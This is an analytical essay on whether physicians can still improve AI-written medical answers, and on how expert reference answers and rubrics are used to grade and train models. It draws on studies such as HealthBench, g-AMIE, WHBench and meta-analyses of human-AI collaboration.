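### Physicians who edit an AI's answer

The closest parallel to OpenAI's comparison is a Google study, *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025). It tested g-AMIE, a version of AMIE that interviews patients but leaves all medical advice to a physician. Actors played patients in 60 scenarios. After each text interview, g-AMIE drafted a message to the patient and a clinical note with possible diagnoses and a plan. A supervising physician could edit both before approving the message. Other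 physicians then rated the drafts and the edited versions.

Early-career physicians also interviewed the actors and wrote notes for all 60 scenarios, as did a group of nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The supervisors edited these notes as well as g-AMIE's, without knowing whether a person or g-AMIE had written each one. The table shows how often the edits improved the diagnoses, calculated from the percentages in the paper.

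| Who wrote the draft | Scenarios in which editing improved the diagnoses |
|---|---|
| g-AMIE | 4 of 60 |
| Early-career physicians | 12 of 60 |
| Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | 10 of 60 |

Editing made g-AMIE's diagnoses worse in 13 scenarios, about three times as many as it improved. Yet the same supervisors, using the same software, improved the human clinicians' diagnoses much more often. This suggests they could make useful edits but had less to fix in g-AMIE's drafts, which were better to begin with. It also makes deference to AI a less likely explanation, although g-AMIE's notes were much longer and the supervisors may have recognised them. Vedadi and colleagues add that some of the contrast could be regression to the mean. A draft that gets an unusually high first rating will tend to get a lower second one, whatever the editor does.

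In their edits, the supervisors consistently corrected details that g-AMIE had made up or misstated, and they improved its recommendations for follow-up. But they tended to worsen its choice of tests, which was one of its strengths. Overall, the raters found no significant improvement in the diagnoses or treatment plans.

The supervisors and raters also disagreed about what needed changing. Across all three groups, the supervisors thought about 40% of the sections they reviewed needed a clinically significant edit. The raters thought 43% of g-AMIE's patient messages had not been edited appropriately. Vedadi and colleagues suggest that the supervisors and raters may have imagined different clinics, with different tests available and different uses for the notes. The same could be true of the physicians who edited HealthBench drafts and those who wrote the rubrics.

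Google was testing its own system, so this study has the same conflict of interest as OpenAI's. But physicians gave the main ratings, rather than an AI grader applying a rubric to each conversation. So a failure to improve AI drafts is not just a result of how HealthBench scores answers.

Another editing study, *Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025), reports how many AI drafts physicians left unchanged, a figure missing from the reports on HealthBench. Nine eye surgeons in India answered 144 questions about cataract surgery in three ways: writing answers from scratch, editing drafts by GPT-4o, and telling GPT-4o how to revise its drafts. When they could edit directly, they left 110 of the 144 drafts unchanged and spent an average of 28 seconds on each. They were unpaid volunteers, so physicians with more time or a fee might have changed more.

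Other surgeons in the study rated the answers from the editing condition as more accurate, more complete and safer than those written from scratch. But three-quarters of the answers from the editing condition were GPT-4o's own text, so this mainly shows that GPT-4o's drafts were better than the surgeons' quick replies, which averaged only 90 characters. Sharma and colleagues didn't have the raters score the edited drafts in their original form, so the study can't show how much the edits helped.

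Some edits clearly mattered. One draft told patients that surgeons don't put a needle into the eye during cataract surgery, and a surgeon corrected it. Another told them to fast for six hours, though one of the surgeons said two hours is enough under local anaesthesia. But one surgeon left in a draft's advice to wait one week before washing their hair because it was "not completely wrong," although the surgeon would have told patients to wait two weeks.

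Corrections like the one about the needle can justify having a physician check every answer, even if they hardly change the average score. If a physician adds 40 points to 3 answers out of 100 and leaves the rest alone, the average rises by only 1.2 points, which a small study would probably miss. Human review can have a much larger effect when serious errors are common, as in the study of clinical notes mentioned earlier.

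### Evidence from outside medicine

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, in medicine and many other fields. Every experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. They distinguish augmentation, in which people do better with AI than without it, from synergy, in which the two together do better than either alone. If the reports are accurate, OpenAI's 2025 result shows augmentation but not synergy.

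To compare experiments with different scoring scales, Vaccaro and colleagues used Hedges' $g$, which is roughly the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation:

$$g \approx \frac{\bar x_1 - \bar x_2}{s}$$

If scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, a $g$ of −0.25 means that the combination scored 5 points lower.

The same researchers later repeated the analysis for generative AI such as ChatGPT in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026). They used AI agents to find the studies and extract the data from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis.

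| Humans with AI, compared with | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Humans alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Whichever was better alone, the humans or the AI | −0.23 | −0.35 |

In both analyses, AI helped people, but the combination did worse on average than the better of the person or the AI alone. All four confidence intervals exclude zero. The newer figure for synergy is less secure than the size of the collection suggests, because only 171 of its 1,955 measurements include a score for the AI alone. The researchers also checked only small samples of the agents' work by hand. Results varied widely among experiments in both analyses, so neither average predicts what will happen in a particular job.

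OpenAI has also compared its models with experts outside medicine. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tested models on tasks based on the real work of professionals in 44 occupations, who had 14 years of experience on average. The best models were approaching the experts in the quality of the finished work. In health, by contrast, OpenAI's models had reportedly overtaken unassisted physicians, perhaps because a chat reply is easier for a model to produce than a complete piece of professional work. *GDPval* also examined whether models under human oversight could be cheaper and faster than an expert working alone, but that doesn't tell us whether the expert's review improves the model's work. Since the benchmark is OpenAI's own, it isn't independent support for the HealthBench result.

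### What determines whether an expert adds anything?

In the 2024 meta-analysis, the effect of combining people with AI depended heavily on which was better alone. When people were better, the combination outperformed both ($g$ = 0.46). When the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI's own ($g$ = −0.54).

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from one set of experiments, which used the same interface and AI systems of equal accuracy.

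| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

People improved on the AI for birds but not for hotel reviews. To raise accuracy on birds from 73% to 90%, they must have corrected at least 17 of every 27 mistakes the AI made. Vaccaro and colleagues think that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

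A simple formula shows why this gets harder as the AI improves. Suppose a share $a$ of the AI's statements are right. An expert corrects a share $c$ of the wrong ones and spoils a share $h$ of the right ones. The expert then changes the share of right statements by

$$c\,(1-a) - h\,a$$

A physician who corrects 30% of an AI's mistakes and spoils 5% of what it gets right would improve a draft in which 70% of the statements are right, but worsen one in which 90% are. The share of correct statements would rise by 5.5 percentage points (9 − 3.5) in the first draft and fall by 1.5 (3 − 4.5) in the second, which has fewer mistakes to correct and more good statements to spoil. Physicians' contribution could therefore have disappeared between September 2024 and April 2025 without any change in their skill or effort. Vedadi and colleagues' results fit this account, since the supervisors improved the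 human notes, which were weaker, more often than g-AMIE's.

But the difference in ability doesn't fully explain OpenAI's results. If The Decoder's ranking is right, the September 2024 models already wrote better answers than unassisted physicians, but assisted physicians still improved on them. Judging by the meta-analysis, that improvement is the more surprising of OpenAI's two results.

The kind of task may explain it. In most of the experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis, people chose from a fixed set of options, so anyone who disagreed with the AI had to replace its answer. A physician editing a written reply can keep what is good in it and add a missing warning. For tasks that involved creating something, such as text or an image, the average effect was positive ($g$ = 0.19), significantly better than for decisions ($g$ = −0.27). However, the figure for creative tasks comes from only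 34 measurements, and its confidence interval includes zero. Ability may also explain part of the difference, because *AutoAnalysis* found that AI was much better than people at decisions but about as good as them at creative tasks.

How people and AI divide the work could matter too, but there is less evidence for this. Only three experiments in the 2024 analysis gave people and AI separate parts of a task, and their average result was positive but very uncertain. *AutoAnalysis* found a significant association between dividing the work and better results from the combination, but the division may not have caused the improvement, since those experiments may have differed in other ways.

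The best-supported of these explanations is that AI answers contain fewer and fewer mistakes that an expert can recognise and fix, which makes the 2025 HealthBench result unsurprising. But the trials that compare physicians with an AI alone used models no newer than o3 and GPT-4.1, so they can't show whether physicians could improve the drafts of current models. The g-AMIE study suggests that physicians could try editing only part of a draft. Its supervisors improved the follow-up advice but made the choice of tests worse, so they might have improved the drafts overall by editing only the follow-up advice.

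## What does the result mean for expert-written reference answers?

The HealthBench result is a strong reason not to use whole expert answers as training targets for the best models, because there is little reason to train a model to write like physicians if they can't improve its answers. It is only a weak reason not to use expert answers as grading keys, since a short, plain answer can still contain the right dose. OpenAI used them as a human baseline in this comparison, and the result doesn't undermine that use, but how informative the baseline is depends on the conditions under which the physicians wrote.

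### Imitating expert answers

Training a model to imitate reference answers should raise its score if they are better than what it already writes, and lower it if they are worse. Unassisted physicians' answers were therefore probably poor targets even for the September 2024 models. Those models could still have learned something from physicians' edited versions of their drafts, but the edited versions of the April 2025 drafts were no better than the drafts themselves, as far as the rubrics could measure.

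Bablani, Gupta and Chen (2026), in *Rubrics as Privileged Information for Open-Ended Generation*, trained three small open models to imitate HealthBench's reference answers. They also tried a less direct method. A copy of the model is given either the reference answer or the rubric, the original model writes an answer without either, and training moves the original's word-by-word predictions towards the copy's. The table gives scores on 2,500 other HealthBench conversations, and its last two columns show the best of several versions.

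| Model | Before training | Imitating reference answers | Copy sees the reference answer | Copy sees the rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16.9% | 13.6% | 17.2% | 21.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 26.9% | 25.1% | 27.4% | 34.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14.1% | 18.9% | 13.4% | 21.3% |

Imitation lowered the scores of both Qwen models and raised the score of Llama, the weakest of the three. This roughly fits the idea that imitation helps only models that are worse than their targets. But Qwen2.5-7B started less than 3 points above Llama and lost more than Qwen2.5-14B, so ability can't be the whole explanation. Imitation also made the models worse at following instructions. On a separate test, Qwen2.5-7B fell from 57% to 43% and Qwen2.5-14B from 52% to 37%.

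Part of the problem is that a reference answer is only one of many good answers. Bablani and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B a reference answer, then compared the probability it assigned to each word of that answer with the probability it assigned to the words of other answers that also satisfied the rubric. The reference answer's words were about three times as likely. When they gave the model the rubric instead, the reference answer's words were only half as likely as those of the other good answers. A model that learns from a single reference answer therefore also learns that answer's arbitrary choices, such as the order of the advice.

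These experiments are only indirect evidence about the best models, which are far stronger than the three used here. It is also unclear how much of the reference text physicians wrote. Gunjal and colleagues describe 4,203 of HealthBench's "ideal" answers as vetted by licensed clinicians, which would also be true of a model's draft that clinicians had edited. Bablani and colleagues don't report how the reference answers scored. The Qwen models may have got worse because those answers were poor, or because small models copy an answer's style more easily than its content.

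Individual corrections could still be worth training on. The supervisors in the g-AMIE study consistently fixed details the model had made up, and HealthBench's rubrics would often give no credit for these fixes. A developer could collect such corrections and train the model to avoid the original mistakes without teaching it to write like a busy physician.

### Grading with expert answers

A grading key can be useful without being better than the answer it grades. For example, a list of correct doses would be a poor reply to a patient, but a grader can use it to find a wrong dose in a well-written reply.

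The same reference answers can be much more useful for grading than for imitation. Li, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *ARES*, trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on about 100,000 questions with reference answers. The model scored 35.8 on HealthBench when it was trained to imitate the references, and 50.1 when a grader rewarded it for writing answers similar to them. Training with a separate rubric for each question gave a score of 41.5. In Gunjal and colleagues' experiment, reference answers also worked better for grading than for imitation.

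The model that Li and colleagues rewarded for similarity to a reference scored 10.5 on a test of following instructions, while the one trained with rubrics scored 54.9. Similarity to a reference is evidently a bad measure of whether an answer does what the user asked, and the way a developer uses a reference matters a great deal. But another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrote the references from web documents, so the experiment doesn't show that experts should write them.

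*WHBench* (Maurya, Govindgari and Kumar, 2026) did use experts. Four to six volunteer clinicians answered each of its 47 questions about women's health without seeing each other's answers or any model's. The experts' answers averaged 94 words, while model answers typically run to between 200 and 500. Claude Sonnet 4.6 grades each answer on the same 23 criteria, using all the experts' answers to that question and a checklist specific to it.

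One question asks for the standard dose of folic acid in pregnancy and the dose for someone taking valproate, an epilepsy drug. If an expert writes down the two doses with one sentence of explanation, and is right, the grader can check the model's doses. But suppose the model's answer continues for another 300 words, recommending a blood test and discussing whether to change the epilepsy drug before pregnancy, and the expert's answer mentions neither. The expert may think the blood test is useless or too obvious to mention, or may have overlooked it and would agree that it is a good idea. The grader can't tell which, so it can't use the expert's answer to judge whether the rest of the model's answer is correct or needed.

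Several experts help with this. If each one has a probability $p$ of mentioning a relevant point, and they write independently, the probability that at least one of $n$ experts mentions it is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If 30% of experts would mention a point, the chance that at least one does rises from 30% with one expert to 83% with five. The real improvement is probably smaller, because clinicians with similar training tend to leave out the same things. Comparing several answers can also reveal mistakes in the answer key. If four experts give one threshold and the fifth gives another, the fifth may be relying on an old guideline, or more than one threshold may be acceptable. WHBench's panel included gynaecologists, fertility nurses and orthopaedic surgeons with general medical training, so some disagreement is likely, but Maurya and colleagues don't report how often the experts agreed.

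WHBench has several expert answers per question, but its grades for single responses are still unreliable. Two graders, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, agreed only 52% of the time on whether a response was correct, partially correct or incorrect. However, they ranked the models in nearly the same order (a correlation of 0.92). Expert answers of this kind are therefore good enough for comparing models over many questions, but a developer who wants to know whether a particular answer is safe still needs an expert to read it.

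### Turning expert answers into rubrics

A developer can also use an expert answer to write a rubric. This keeps the expert's facts but doesn't require the model's answer to resemble the expert's text. In Gunjal and colleagues' comparison, the best training rubrics were the ones OpenAI's o3-mini wrote from reference answers. When o3-mini wrote rubrics without references, the trained model scored 3.5 points lower on HealthBench. But GPT-4o, a stronger rubric writer, closed about half of that gap without references. Current models are much stronger than GPT-4o and might close the rest, but this would need to be tested.

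Gunjal and colleagues also tested how well rubrics help a grader recognise the better of two answers. They took about 3,000 of HealthBench's "ideal" answers and had o3 write a worse version of each. Graders picked the original more often with rubrics based on reference answers than with rubrics written without them. But this test probably favours reference-based rubrics, because a rubric written from the "ideal" answer would naturally fit that answer better than the worse version.

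Outside medicine, *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) likewise found that models wrote better research plans when the grader used in training could see a reference solution. So references seem to help, but the evidence comes from small models, and the gain in Gunjal and colleagues' HealthBench experiment was only a few points.

A rubric based on a reference answer can also include that answer's arbitrary choices. Gunjal and colleagues give an example about a patient whose blood is dangerously acidic. The reference answer calculates a total bicarbonate deficit of 780 milliequivalents, then recommends giving about 150 over the first four hours as a cautious start. The rubric makes "about 150" an essential criterion. An answer that recommended 100 and another blood test would fail that criterion, even if many specialists would accept the plan. The instructions for writing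 these rubrics describe the reference as "not necessarily exhaustive" and to be used only as guidance, but the rubric still included this criterion. With several independent expert answers, the rubric could have given a range of doses.

Developers may not need an expert answer for every question. In *Rethinking Reward Supervision* (2026), one model writes a rubric using the reference answer, and a second model learns to write similar rubrics from the question alone. Once trained, the second model needs no references. *Compute as Teacher* (Jayalath, Goel and colleagues, 2025) uses no experts. Its model answers a question several times, a frozen earlier version merges the answers into one, and the training criteria come from the merged answer. The trained model often wrote better answers than the merged ones. A reference can therefore be worse than the answers it helps to produce, so physicians'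 answers may still be a useful source of criteria even when a model outscores them.

In *A Rubric-Based Controlled Comparison of Frontier Language Models*, Ismail, Chen and Merali (2026) argue that rubrics should start with the clinician, because a rubric based on model output may miss whatever all the models miss. In their method, a practising clinician invents a difficult case in their own specialty and drafts the best answer they can. That answer is then broken down into weighted criteria, and a second clinician reviews the rubric. Five cases produced 184 criteria, of which 108 had the highest weight because failing them could seriously affect the patient.

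GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each met between 32% and 42% of these critical criteria, and 55 of the 108 were met by none of them. In one case, a patient with a ruptured aorta has to travel to another hospital for surgery. The clinician's answer says the team should not attempt resuscitation if the patient's heart stops on the way, because survival is very unlikely. None of the models clearly said this. Models that tend to add more advice may be especially prone to miss when doctors should stop.

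So at least some clinicians can write down important things that strong models leave out. It is much less clear how often this happens. Ismail and colleagues kept a case only if the three models averaged below 60%, which guaranteed low scores. One obstetric case accounts for 33 of the 55 criteria that every model missed. In the other four cases, every model missed the same 22 of 70 criteria, or 31%. The clinicians also designed the cases themselves, so they knew where the difficulty was, whereas the physicians in OpenAI's comparison had to find it in someone else's conversation.

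### Expert answers as a human baseline

It would be easy to conclude from WHBench that models are still worse than clinicians, since the best one, Claude Opus 4.6, scored only 72.1%. But Maurya and colleagues never scored the experts' own answers, and the rubric would probably be hard on them. Its raw scores run from −58 to +92, which they convert to a percentage:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{raw} + 58}{150} \times 100$$

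Suppose an expert's brief answer meets every criterion for accuracy and safety but fails these six:

| Criterion | Points if met | Points if failed |
|---|---|---|
| Considers other diagnoses | +3 | −1 |
| Covers follow-up and monitoring | +3 | −2 |
| Explains where the evidence is changing | +3 | −2 |
| Considers the patient's social circumstances | +3 | −2 |
| Expresses appropriate uncertainty | +4 | −3 |
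| Cites a guideline | +3 | −2 |

The answer misses 19 points and loses another 12, for a raw score of 61 and a final score of 79.3%. WHBench counts an answer as correct only if it scores at least 80%, so it would label this one partially correct. An answer good enough to serve as the reference for grading could therefore be graded as only partially correct itself.

The instructions also matter. Maurya and colleagues told the models to cite guidelines, state how certain they were, mention recent changes and flag emergencies, all of which earn points. They don't say whether the experts received the same instructions. A volunteer who just answers the question will leave out most of these details. Adjusting for length could make up for some of the lost points, but it can't show what the expert would have written if asked for more.

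Ismail and colleagues' method has the opposite problem because each rubric comes from one clinician's answer. That answer should earn nearly full marks, so comparing its score with the models' 37% to 47% would be meaningless. A fair baseline would come from other clinicians' answers, though the hospital doctors' low scores on ClinConsensus suggest that they might not do well either. Ismail and colleagues could ask a second specialist to answer each of the five cases under the same conditions as the models. If those specialists also missed half the critical criteria, the rubrics would mostly reflect what one clinician chose to write down.

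## Can physicians who cannot improve an answer still write the rubric for it?

If physicians can't improve a model's answer, perhaps they shouldn't write the rubric that grades it either. The argument has three premises:

1. Physicians could not raise the scores of the April 2025 drafts.
2. Someone who cannot improve an answer cannot recognise a better one.
3. A rubric is no better than its author's ability to recognise good answers.

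It would follow that physicians' rubrics no longer separate good answers from better ones.

That conclusion undermines the evidence for it. OpenAI measured the physicians' edits with rubrics, and if those rubrics can't separate good answers from better ones, the physicians may have improved the drafts without raising their scores. Anyone who accepts the conclusion therefore needs other evidence that physicians had little to add. Google's g-AMIE study provides some, because the physicians who rated the edited notes found no significant overall improvement either.

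The most doubtful premise is that people who can't improve an answer can't recognise a better one.

### Recognising a good answer and writing one

Suppose one reply about the toddler's fever asks whether the family has recently been to a country with malaria, and another doesn't. A physician who wouldn't have thought of the question may still see at once that it makes the reply better, because it's easier to remember why travel matters when someone else has brought it up.

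Someone writing a rubric doesn't get that help from answers that models write later, and has to think of the travel question unprompted, as they would when writing an answer. Writing a rubric is easier in other ways, because they don't have to phrase the advice, put it in order or keep it short. A physician who would leave a rare warning sign out of a reply to avoid frightening the parent can still list it as a criterion.

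Physicians are moderately good at recognising the better of two answers. In *ClinAlign* (2026), three physicians compared pairs of answers to medical questions, taken from public collections in which ordinary users had already picked a favourite. All three physicians agreed on 55.2% of the pairs and split two to one on the rest. Three people choosing at random would all agree only 25% of the time, so the physicians shared some standards. They also agreed with one another more than with the users. Some of the splits may have occurred because the two answers were about equally good.

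Narrower questions may be easier to answer. *RubricsTree* (2026) compared two automated evaluators with a panel of six experts. The evaluator that applied general principles agreed with the panel at a Cohen's kappa of 0.431, and the one that used many separate yes/no questions reached 0.787, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The evaluators may have differed in other ways, but the result suggests that a physician who can't say which of two long replies is better could still write useful criteria for parts of them.

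The argument also depends on treating physicians as one person. The physician who wrote the rubric for a conversation may not have edited the draft, and an emergency physician may list something that a dermatologist wouldn't think to add. Pooling several physicians' knowledge in one rubric would help more, but HealthBench only partly does this. According to *Medmarks* (2026), multiple physicians validated the 34 shared criteria. The tens of thousands of other criteria belong to single conversations, so a second reader is less likely to have checked them for errors such as a wrong dose.

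### What o3 left out

The best evidence against the argument comes from HealthBench itself. The Decoder reports that o3 scored 0.60, which means it missed 40% of the available points. If physicians could only have listed what o3 would already include, it would have scored close to 100%. The physicians who wrote the rubrics could therefore describe a better answer than o3's, at least by their own standards.

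When physicians edited the drafts, they didn't supply what was missing. If they had recovered just a quarter of the missing points and lost none, a 60-point draft would have risen to 70. With the spread of scores assumed earlier, a gain that large would have been detectable even in a comparison of 100 conversations. This estimate assumes that o3 did about as well on the conversations in the editing comparison as on the whole benchmark.

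The simplest explanation is that the editors didn't see the criteria. None of the reports mentions that they did. Without the list to check the draft against, an editor has to guess which of many possible additions the rubric's author chose.

*Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* (Skalnes, Price and colleagues, 2026) found that this guess is hard even for a strong model. GPT-5.6-Terra answered 105 HealthBench questions, none from the Hard subset. Three other models each wrote a rubric for every question without seeing the physicians' rubric. GPT-5.6-Terra then edited its answers, changing as little as possible, to meet all the criteria in one of the model-written rubrics. Skalnes and colleagues counted how many of the physicians' criteria the original answer had failed but the edited answer met.

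The edits made with Claude Opus 5's rubrics gained only 11% of the physicians' unmet criteria. The gain with the other two models' rubrics was not distinguishable from zero. When GPT-5.6-Terra edited answers to meet one unmet model-written criterion at a time, 82–87% of the edits gained no physician criterion.

So an editor can have a detailed and sensible idea of a better answer and still miss most of what the rubric's author wanted. If all criteria were worth the same and physicians editing o3's drafts did about as well as GPT-5.6-Terra did with Opus 5's rubrics, they would recover roughly 11% of o3's missing 40 points, or 4.4 points. A comparison of 100 conversations could not reliably distinguish that gain from zero.

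The results were very different when GPT-5.6-Terra made its answers worse. Answers edited to fail every model-written criterion also failed 55–70% of the physicians' criteria they had previously met. Evidently physicians and models mostly agree about the core of a good answer but not about what to add to it.

Physicians may disagree with one another in the same way about what to add. One might add a follow-up plan to the fever reply, while the rubric's author wanted a warning about another medicine.

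Some of the unmet criteria may also be ones that few other physicians would ask for. These would make o3's shortfall look larger than it was. A model that met every criterion would have learned the rubric authors' habits as well as better medicine. The score of 0.60 therefore shows that the authors could ask for more than o3 gave, but not that everything they asked for would have helped the user.

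Skalnes and colleagues also checked whether physicians' answers score higher than deliberately bad ones on physicians' rubrics. The physicians' answers scored higher only about 60% of the time, though ties counted as failures. The bad answers came from a small model asked to satisfy a rubric from an unrelated conversation, and they weren't always very bad. In a separate check, asking models to do this usually lowered the share of physicians' criteria met by only 10–20%. Even so, 60% is low, and Skalnes and colleagues take it as a reason not to assume that a physician's answer will score well on a physician's rubric.

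### Do physicians agree on whether an answer meets a criterion?

A rubric needs criteria that different physicians would apply the same way. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* examined 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians, who decided whether models' answers met the 34 shared criteria. Physicians disagreed in 22.5% of the 29,511 cases, where each case is one answer checked against one criterion.

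Chance alone could produce much of the 77.5% agreement. The physicians marked the criterion as met 77% of the time, so two people guessing at that rate would agree in about 65% of cases ($0.77^2 + 0.23^2$).

The study also divides the variation in the met/not-met decisions by source:

| Source of variation | Share |
|---|---|
| Which physician made the decision | 2.4% |
| Which criterion it was | 15.8% |
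| Everything specific to the case | 81.8% |

The small share for physicians means that few of them were consistently strict or lenient. Removing the judgments of the seven most unusual physicians reduced the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points, so a few unusual graders do not explain the disagreement.

The 81.8% is not all disagreement, however. Some answers plainly meet a criterion and others plainly don't, and this difference is specific to the case too. A rough calculation can separate the two. If two physicians judge each case and disagree with probability $d$, the variance within cases is

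$$\frac{d}{2} = \frac{0.225}{2} \approx 0.11$$

About 60% of the total variance of 0.18 comes from physicians disagreeing about the same case, and the rest comes from differences between cases.

Physicians disagreed least about answers that were clearly good or clearly bad. Part of this pattern is automatic, because the study used the same judgments to measure both quality and disagreement. When it left out each case's own judgments, the pattern was weaker but still there. If physicians split mainly on borderline cases, they are most likely to disagree about small improvements that move an answer from just failing a criterion to just meeting it. That gives the argument some support. But an edit that adds a missing dose or warning should be much easier to recognise.

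Missing information seems to cause more disagreement among physicians than unsettled medicine does. They disagreed in 28.0% of cases when a conversation lacked context or was ambiguously worded, 13.4% when the only uncertainty was medical, and 13.2% when nothing was uncertain. If the parent doesn't give the child's age, one physician may picture a baby and another a three-year-old. The physician who writes a rubric and the one who edits a draft could also picture different patients, and more complete conversations would make that less likely.

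These figures probably understate disagreement across the whole benchmark, because they cover only criteria that several physicians had validated. They also measure whether physicians apply a criterion the same way, not whether they would have written it.

### Faults in the criteria themselves

A physician can know exactly what a good answer needs and still write a poor criterion. In the September 2026 audit of HealthBench Professional, Dixit and Hosseini had five AI models look for eight common faults in the physicians' criteria. The table shows how often GPT-5.4, their main judge, flagged each fault and how often a majority of the five models did.

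| Fault | GPT-5.4 | Majority of five |
|---|---|---|
| Has the wrong aim or is too rigid | 65.4% | 55.9% |
| Uses subjective terms | 40.7% | 16.4% |
| Combines several requirements | 29.6% | 11.3% |
| Requires a fact check but gives no basis for it | 23.3% | 20.6% |
| Rubric lacks a criterion that the question calls for | 97.7% | 89.1% |

The last row gives the share of conversations, and the others give the share of criteria.

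These rates depend heavily on the judge. The fault most relevant to the argument is a rubric's failure to separate better answers from worse ones, and judges found it in anywhere from 12.4% to 89.7% of conversations. They also often flagged different criteria, with kappas of only 0.08 to 0.30. Models agreed much more when they used the criteria to grade answers, with kappas of 0.74 to 0.88.

No clinician checked the flags, and some may wrongly penalise expertise. The "wrong aim or too rigid" category includes requirements for information the user didn't ask for, but the most valuable part of a medical answer may be something the user didn't know to ask about. For example, if a parent asks only about the dose of a fever medicine, a physician might reasonably require a warning about a stiff neck.

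The regrading described earlier provides better evidence that combined requirements affect scores. Splitting "at least one of the following" criteria lowered the average score in the conversations that contained them by 8.4 points with one grader and 15.9 with another. Splitting "all of the following" criteria raised it by 18.9 points. The six models still ranked in the same order, and none of the 15 gaps between pairs changed significantly.

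The wording could matter more when physicians edit drafts, since an edit may change only one or two details. Suppose a criterion lists three warning signs and the draft mentions one. Adding a second sign won't raise the score if the criterion requires all three, because one is still missing, or if it requires at least one, because the draft already has full marks. Either wording can miss a real improvement that separate criteria would reward. Fixing this weakness in how physicians wrote down what they wanted takes skill in designing tests more than medical knowledge. The audit covers HealthBench Professional, though, so it doesn't show how often this happened in the 2025 comparison.

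### Should criteria come from guidelines instead?

A clear criterion may still rest on one physician's opinion. In *Rethinking Evidence Hierarchies in Medical Language Benchmarks*, Mutisya, Gitau and colleagues (2025) argue that HealthBench risks turning regional biases and individual clinicians' habits into a standard. They are especially concerned about poorer countries, because HealthBench includes little on neglected tropical diseases and its criteria may not match local guidelines. They propose linking each criterion to a specific version of a clinical guideline and giving more weight to criteria with stronger evidence.

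Basing rubric criteria on guidelines would also weaken the claim that a rubric is no better than its author's judgment. Guidelines draw on systematic reviews of many studies. A physician who couldn't improve a draft from memory could still take the right treatment threshold from a guideline and make it a criterion.

*GAPS* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) goes further and has an AI agent write the rubrics. The agent searches a guideline and related evidence, then lists what an answer should contain and which errors would be unsafe. It was used to produce 92 questions about lung cancer with 1,691 criteria. The questions come from the same evidence, so they exclude cases with no support in it. Only 7 of the 92 concern decisions that the evidence partly supports. GPT-5 scored 0.45 on these and 0.72 on questions of fact. Physicians' opinions are most useful in these partly supported cases, because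 the guideline doesn't settle what to do.

Guidelines also can't supply many of HealthBench's criteria. A guideline can list the signs that a feverish child needs urgent care, but it is unlikely to cover how to explain them to a frightened parent. Guidelines also differ between countries. Zheng and colleagues point out that HealthBench doesn't cover guidelines specific to China, while their own benchmark uses cases adapted to Chinese practice.

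Rubric writers would meet most of this objection if they linked each criterion to a guideline where one exists and used physicians' judgment for the rest. This would also show which criteria rest on opinion and therefore most need a second physician's review.

### Merits that no author thought of

Even a rubric with well-worded and well-supported criteria gives no points for a merit its author didn't foresee. In a chemistry example from *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025), the question is how to test for carbon dioxide, and the only criterion is that the answer mentions limewater turning milky. Two answers get full marks, although one adds the useful fact that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide and the other adds a true but irrelevant detail about acidity.

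Let $R$ be an answer's value on the listed criteria and $H$ its value on everything the author left out. The true difference between answers $a$ and $b$ is then

$$U_b - U_a = (R_b - R_a) + (H_b - H_a)$$

The rubric measures only the first bracket. If $b$ earns 5 points more on the listed criteria but is worth 8 points less on the unlisted ones, the rubric gives $b$ the higher score even though it is the worse answer. This matters more as models improve, because when two answers both meet nearly all the listed criteria, the first bracket is close to zero and almost all of the difference between them is in the second. The inserted errors that HealthBench's rubrics failed to penalise are an example of the same problem, except that the criteria left out faults rather than merits.

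Telling the best answers apart is especially important in training. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, show that under a standard form of reinforcement learning, training multiplies the probability of an answer with reward $r$ by an amount proportional to

$$e^{r/\beta}$$

where a smaller $\beta$ lets the model move further from its original behaviour. With $\beta = 0.1$, training boosts an answer with a reward of 1.0 about 148 times as much as one with a reward of 0.5. The trained model therefore mostly writes answers near the top of the scale, and a rubric that misjudges those does far more damage than one that misjudges poor answers.

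Zhang and colleagues tried to make rubrics better at distinguishing among the best answers by comparing strong answers. GPT-4.1 first wrote a rubric from the question alone, then looked at two answers and added criteria that captured the differences between them. A small model trained on the original rubrics scored 30.0% on HealthBench. The score was 29.1% when the comparisons used one pair of good answers, 31.6% with one pair of excellent answers, and 35.1% with several pairs of excellent and varied answers. Rezaei and colleagues also got better results when they added criteria from comparisons during training than when they used only rubrics that people had written in advance.

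Models compared the answers in both experiments, but the method suits physicians too, because they only have to recognise a better answer, not imagine one. *ClinAlign* comes close to using physicians this way. GPT-5.1 drafted the criteria, guided by the physicians' majority choice, and two physicians had to approve the final rubric. If one answer in a pair asked about the toddler's travel, the physicians could make that question a criterion even if neither of them would have thought of it. But a later model would still get no credit for asking about travel if neither answer had asked, or if both physicians had taken the question for padding.
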